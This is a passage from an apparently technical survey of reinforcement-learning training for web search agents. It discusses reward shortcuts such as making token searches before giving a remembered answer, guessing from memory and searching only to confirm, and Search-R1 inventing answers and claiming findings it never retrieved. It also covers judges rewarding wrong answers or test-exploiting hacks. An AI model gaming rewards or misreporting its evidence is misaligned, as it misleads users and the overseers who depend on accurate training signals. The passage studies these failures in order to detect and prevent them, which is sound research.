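The rule on tool calls removes the reward for answering purely from memory, but a model can still earn it by making a few quick searches and then giving the answer it remembers. Suppose that in a group of 16, two rollouts recall the answer without tools, two recall it after two quick searches, and twelve do the research and fail. Only the two that searched quickly earn 1. After the software subtracts the group's mean reward, each of them has an advantage of 0.875, and each of the other 14 has −0.125. The update then trains the model to make two searches before giving a remembered answer. Chang and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which arises because the rule checks that the calls ran, not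 whether the answer depends on their results. They look for such cases by inspecting rollouts, but the reward still allows them.

The training records suggest that this shortcut did not become dominant. The number of tool-using rounds per rollout first fell and then rose over the 40 steps. During the fall, the median length dropped by about 4 calls for successful rollouts and about 7 for unsuccessful ones, while the pass rate on held-out questions kept rising. Later, the number of rollouts with more than 45 calls rose from 49 to 133, and the share of them that succeeded rose from 24% to 43%. The median successful rollout still made about 25 calls, far more than the two that the rule requires. The benchmark tests also used a search service that the policy had not met in training, so quirks of the training service do not explain the gains. However, an agent could spend most of 25 calls confirming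 an answer it suspected from the start.

### Guesses that the agent uses search to confirm

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) investigates this behaviour in finished agents. Its developers first tested six models without tools on BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents. On average, the models solved 26.1% of the questions at least once in four attempts (pass@4). The developers then switched search back on but removed every document that supported the correct answer, leaving irrelevant and misleading ones, and the average fell to 6.2%.

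| Model | Solved without tools | Solved with search but no supporting documents |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |

The developers conclude that agents guess an answer from memory, use the web mainly to confirm it, and go wrong when they find no confirmation. The drop in scores is ambiguous evidence for this. Only correct answers count towards the score, so an agent loses the point if it abandons a correct guess that it can't confirm, although a careful researcher might do the same. The drop also shows that the agents did not simply trust their memory over the documents they found.

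Tracing the origin of the agents' queries gives more direct evidence. For every model examined, the key information in more than half of the queries first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a search result. The share exceeded 60% in later rounds. When a search returned a supporting document, the four models tested used it within the next three rounds only 25% to 32% of the time. Research needs hypotheses, so a query that starts from the model's own idea isn't necessarily a shortcut, but an agent that learned from its sources should rely on them more in later rounds.

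Question filters do little to stop an agent from guessing an answer from memory and then searching for confirmation. If a model names the right answer in 5% of its attempts without tools, the question has a 66% chance of passing a closed-book test, meaning that the model fails all eight tries. With search, the same model can check one candidate after another until a page confirms the right one. The question's pass rate may then fall well inside the filter's accepted range, even though every success began with memory. These successes earn the same reward as those of an agent that followed the evidence.

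*LiveBrowseComp* also introduces a benchmark of 335 questions whose answers depend on obscure facts from the 90 days before its construction. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With tools, 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, 14 to 36 points below their BrowseComp scores. People found the two sets about equally hard, solving 31% of the new questions and 30% of the BrowseComp questions. Agents finished many BrowseComp questions within a few search rounds, but this cluster of quick answers largely disappeared on the new benchmark.

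Training questions could also use recent facts, which are hard to recall for any model whose training text ends earlier. This would work only until a newer model was trained on text containing those facts. *LiveBrowseComp* calls for training signals that reward evidence-led discovery, but it does not test one. It also does not isolate the effect of training filters, because it compares finished models from several companies, and these models differ in much more than their training questions.

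### Invented answers when research fails

According to *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), developers train most leading search agents with a right-or-wrong reward for the final answer. *EchoSpec* (2026) shows why this encourages guessing. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an admission of ignorance earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −λ. An agent with probability p of being right expects p − λ(1 − p) from answering, so it should answer only when p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 0.5, that threshold is one in three. With the usual reward, λ and the threshold are both 0, so any guess with some chance of matching the reference has a higher expected reward than admitting ignorance.

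In the same work, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with the method of Search-R1, the earlier 7-billion-parameter search agent, and tested it on questions whose supporting evidence they had deleted. Before training, the model declined to answer 47% of them. Within 100 training steps, the rate fell to between 3% and 14% in three runs. This is strong evidence about the reward, because it compares the same model before and after training. It fits the deduction that admitting ignorance never has a positive advantage under a right-or-wrong reward.

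The training questions in that experiment all had answers that the agent could find. Filters that remove never-solved questions also shift a pool toward questions the agent can answer, and they remove the ones it would most often have reason to decline. However, *EchoSpec* did not compare filtered and unfiltered pools.

Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, tested what finished agents do when the search tool reports that it has found nothing reliable. They took 557 questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA and deleted the passages that answer them from a stored copy of Wikipedia. The tool would normally still return its closest matches, but in the main test it instead returned a short message saying that it had no reliable results and that the index might not contain the information.

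| Agent | Declined to answer, ordinary tool | Declined to answer, tool that refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B | 23% | 97% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 | 1% | 3% |
| Search-R1 | 0% | under 1% |

After the refusals, Search-R1 searched more and then answered anyway, and about 94% of its answers were wrong. In 72% of those wrong attempts, its reasoning included a finding it had never retrieved. In one case, after four refusals in a row, it wrote that it had "found out" who the father of Laertes was. Chandradevan and colleagues point out that its training reward never gave credit for answering "unknown".

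Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 instead answered from memory and were right on 39% of the questions without seeing a passage that contained the answer. These correct answers are useful to the person asking, but nothing in the search results supports them. Both models declined more often when instructed to at the start of the task than when the tool refused.

The gap between Search-R1 and the Qwen models probably overstates the effect of training, because the other agents were told how to answer "unknown" while Search-R1 kept its original prompt, and because the Qwen3 models belong to a later generation. The study did not vary any agent's training, so it cannot isolate the effect of filters either. Its questions come from one encyclopedia, and questions without an answer on the live web may differ.

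Some training methods use groups in which every rollout is wrong to teach an agent when to decline. *BAPO* (2026) rewards rollouts that answer "I don't know" if no rollout in the group is correct. *REIN* (2026) uses a similar test and penalises declining if at least one rollout has found the correct answer. Suppose two of eight rollouts decline, the other six invent answers, and all eight would otherwise score 0. Standard GRPO scaling then gives the two that decline an advantage of 1.62 and the other six −0.54, whatever the size of the reward for declining.

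A method that teaches the agent to decline conflicts with the usual filters. A rule that requires at least one correct answer, like the one in DUPO's published objective, would drop the groups with no correct answers, which are the ones that teach the agent to decline. A rule based on the spread of total rewards would keep them. Screening out never-solved questions before training would leave few such groups. For example, a question with a true pass rate of one in eight produces no correct answer in only 12% of groups of 16 attempts.

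A group of failures is also weak evidence that the agent can't solve a question. At a true pass rate of 10%, all the rollouts fail 43% of the time in a group of eight and 19% of the time in a group of 16. The agent then earns reward for giving up on a question it could sometimes solve. *REIN* treats the result as an estimate that depends on the current policy and the group size. To limit reward hacking, *BAPO* switches off the reward for declining at some points in training, based on how often the agent declines and how varied its rollouts are. If the reference answer is wrong, the agent earns reward for declining, which does less damage than RL-ZVP's penalty on every rollout.

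### Searching more than a question needs

Filtering for hard questions can also produce new behaviors. Li and colleagues report that WebSailor sometimes makes a series of tool calls even on questions that look simple, which they call over-thinking. They do not see this as a clear drawback. After reading individual rollouts, they suggest that in many cases the agent is using different sources to confirm its first finding.

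This defence is plausible. On 200 questions sampled from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, WebSailor outperformed every other method that Li and colleagues tested, so training on hard questions did not stop the agent from answering easy ones. But accuracy alone does not show whether the extra searches were useful. A better test would compare how often a later search corrected a wrong first answer with how often it only repeated what the agent had already found.

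The filter on the imitation data is a more likely source of the habit of making many tool calls than the filter used in reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues kept only successful imitation examples with more than five tool calls, so the model saw no short solutions at that stage. The agent trained on these examples made many tool calls throughout reinforcement learning. An agent that skipped the imitation stage made substantially fewer, although the number rose steadily.

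Adding easy questions back into reinforcement learning would not teach the agent to stop sooner. On an easy question, rollouts with two searches and rollouts with twelve are all correct, so a reward based only on correctness is the same for all of them. The reward has to depend on the number of searches, as it does in SAAS and in the method of Sun and colleagues, which adds a bonus for unused searches.

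Tang and colleagues show that over-searching can arise from the reward alone. When they trained an agent only on answer accuracy, the share of its searches that came after it already had enough evidence rose to about 50%. A fixed penalty on searches lowered accuracy, and training collapsed around step 250 as the agent stopped making searches it needed.

Rufus-Air also trained on a band of hard questions. Its search stage raised the average number of tool-using rounds on BrowseComp from 70.6 to 75.3, but lowered it from 31.6 to 29.8 on Seal-0 and from 33.6 to 28.8 on HLE-Verified, while accuracy improved on both. None of these benchmarks is easy, so the figures don't show how the agent handles simple questions.

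### What filtering hides from developers

Filters also change which training results developers see. NeMo RL, NVIDIA's training software, offers dynamic sampling that keeps only questions whose attempts earned differing rewards. NVIDIA's *An in-depth Walkthrough of DAPO in NeMo RL* advises users to monitor filtered_reward, the average reward over the kept questions. This average describes the data the model learns from but is a poor measure of the model's ability.

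With a right-or-wrong reward and groups of eight, every kept group has between one and seven correct rollouts. The filtered average therefore always lies between 12.5% and 87.5%. For questions that share the same true pass rate, the expected values are:

| True pass rate | Share of groups kept | Average reward in the kept groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 13% |
| 5% | 34% | 15% |
| 50% | 99% | 50% |
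| 90% | 57% | 82% |
| 99% | 8% | 87% |

A model that improves from 90% to 99% on these questions gains only five points on the filtered curve. The curve can also rise while the model gets worse. Suppose that in a batch of 64 questions, the model answers 20 correctly in every rollout, 20 incorrectly in every rollout, and 24 correctly in only some rollouts. Half of these 24 mixed questions average 20% correct and the other half 60%. The raw average over all rollouts is 46% and the filtered average is 40%. If the model can then no longer solve the 12 harder mixed questions, the software drops them because every rollout is wrong. The raw average falls to 43%, but the filtered average rises to 60%.

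Developers can avoid this mistake by plotting the raw average next to the filtered one. NeMo RL also logs how many rounds of rollouts it took to fill each batch. A rising count means that more groups are uniform, either because the model is mastering the questions or because it is failing them. Counting all-correct and all-wrong groups separately would distinguish these cases. A growing number of all-correct groups with few searches would suggest that a shortcut had spread.

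#### One judge for the filter and the reward

A filter can also hide the judge's mistakes if the judge that screens questions also sets the reward, as in Rufus-Air. Suppose this judge consistently accepts a particular wrong answer, such as a king with a similar name, and the policy gives that answer in 30% of its rollouts. Screening then records a pass rate of 30%, and the question has a 75% chance of entering the training set. Training rewards the wrong answer, and the reward curve rises as the policy gives it more often.

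A different judge at the screening stage would probably have recorded no successes, so the filter would have removed the question. Checking one judge's consistency, as Reflection's engineers did, catches erratic grading but not a mistake the judge makes every time.

Chang and colleagues used a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for the final benchmarks, so the improvement of 3.0 to 5.4 points on them is unlikely to come from answers that only the training judge would accept. The rise in training reward could come from such answers.

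#### Uniform groups as a warning

Reflection's engineers used uniform groups when training Beam on programming tasks. Model-based reviewers examined groups with no successful solution to find out whether the task was truly difficult, its requirements were unclear, its software environment was broken or the grading had failed. Other reviewers checked whether suspicious successes had exploited gaps in the tests. The engineers also looked for similar submissions that had received different grades. During training itself, another judge inspected submissions that passed the tests, and those it classified as successful hacks received no reward.

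The same approach could work for web agents. When every rollout in a group is wrong, a reviewer could check whether the search tool failed or whether most rollouts agree on an answer other than the reference. When every rollout is correct, a text search could show whether any page or snippet the agent read contained the answer. Chandradevan and colleagues used this kind of check to identify answers that came from memory. In the example of 64 questions with 40 uniform groups per step, 50 steps would produce 2,000 such groups. The text search could cover all of them, while the slower review by a model might cover only a sample.

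The text search would miss some answers recalled from memory, because an agent that already suspects an answer may search for it by name and find a page that contains it. Chandradevan and colleagues noticed that the Claude models often did this.
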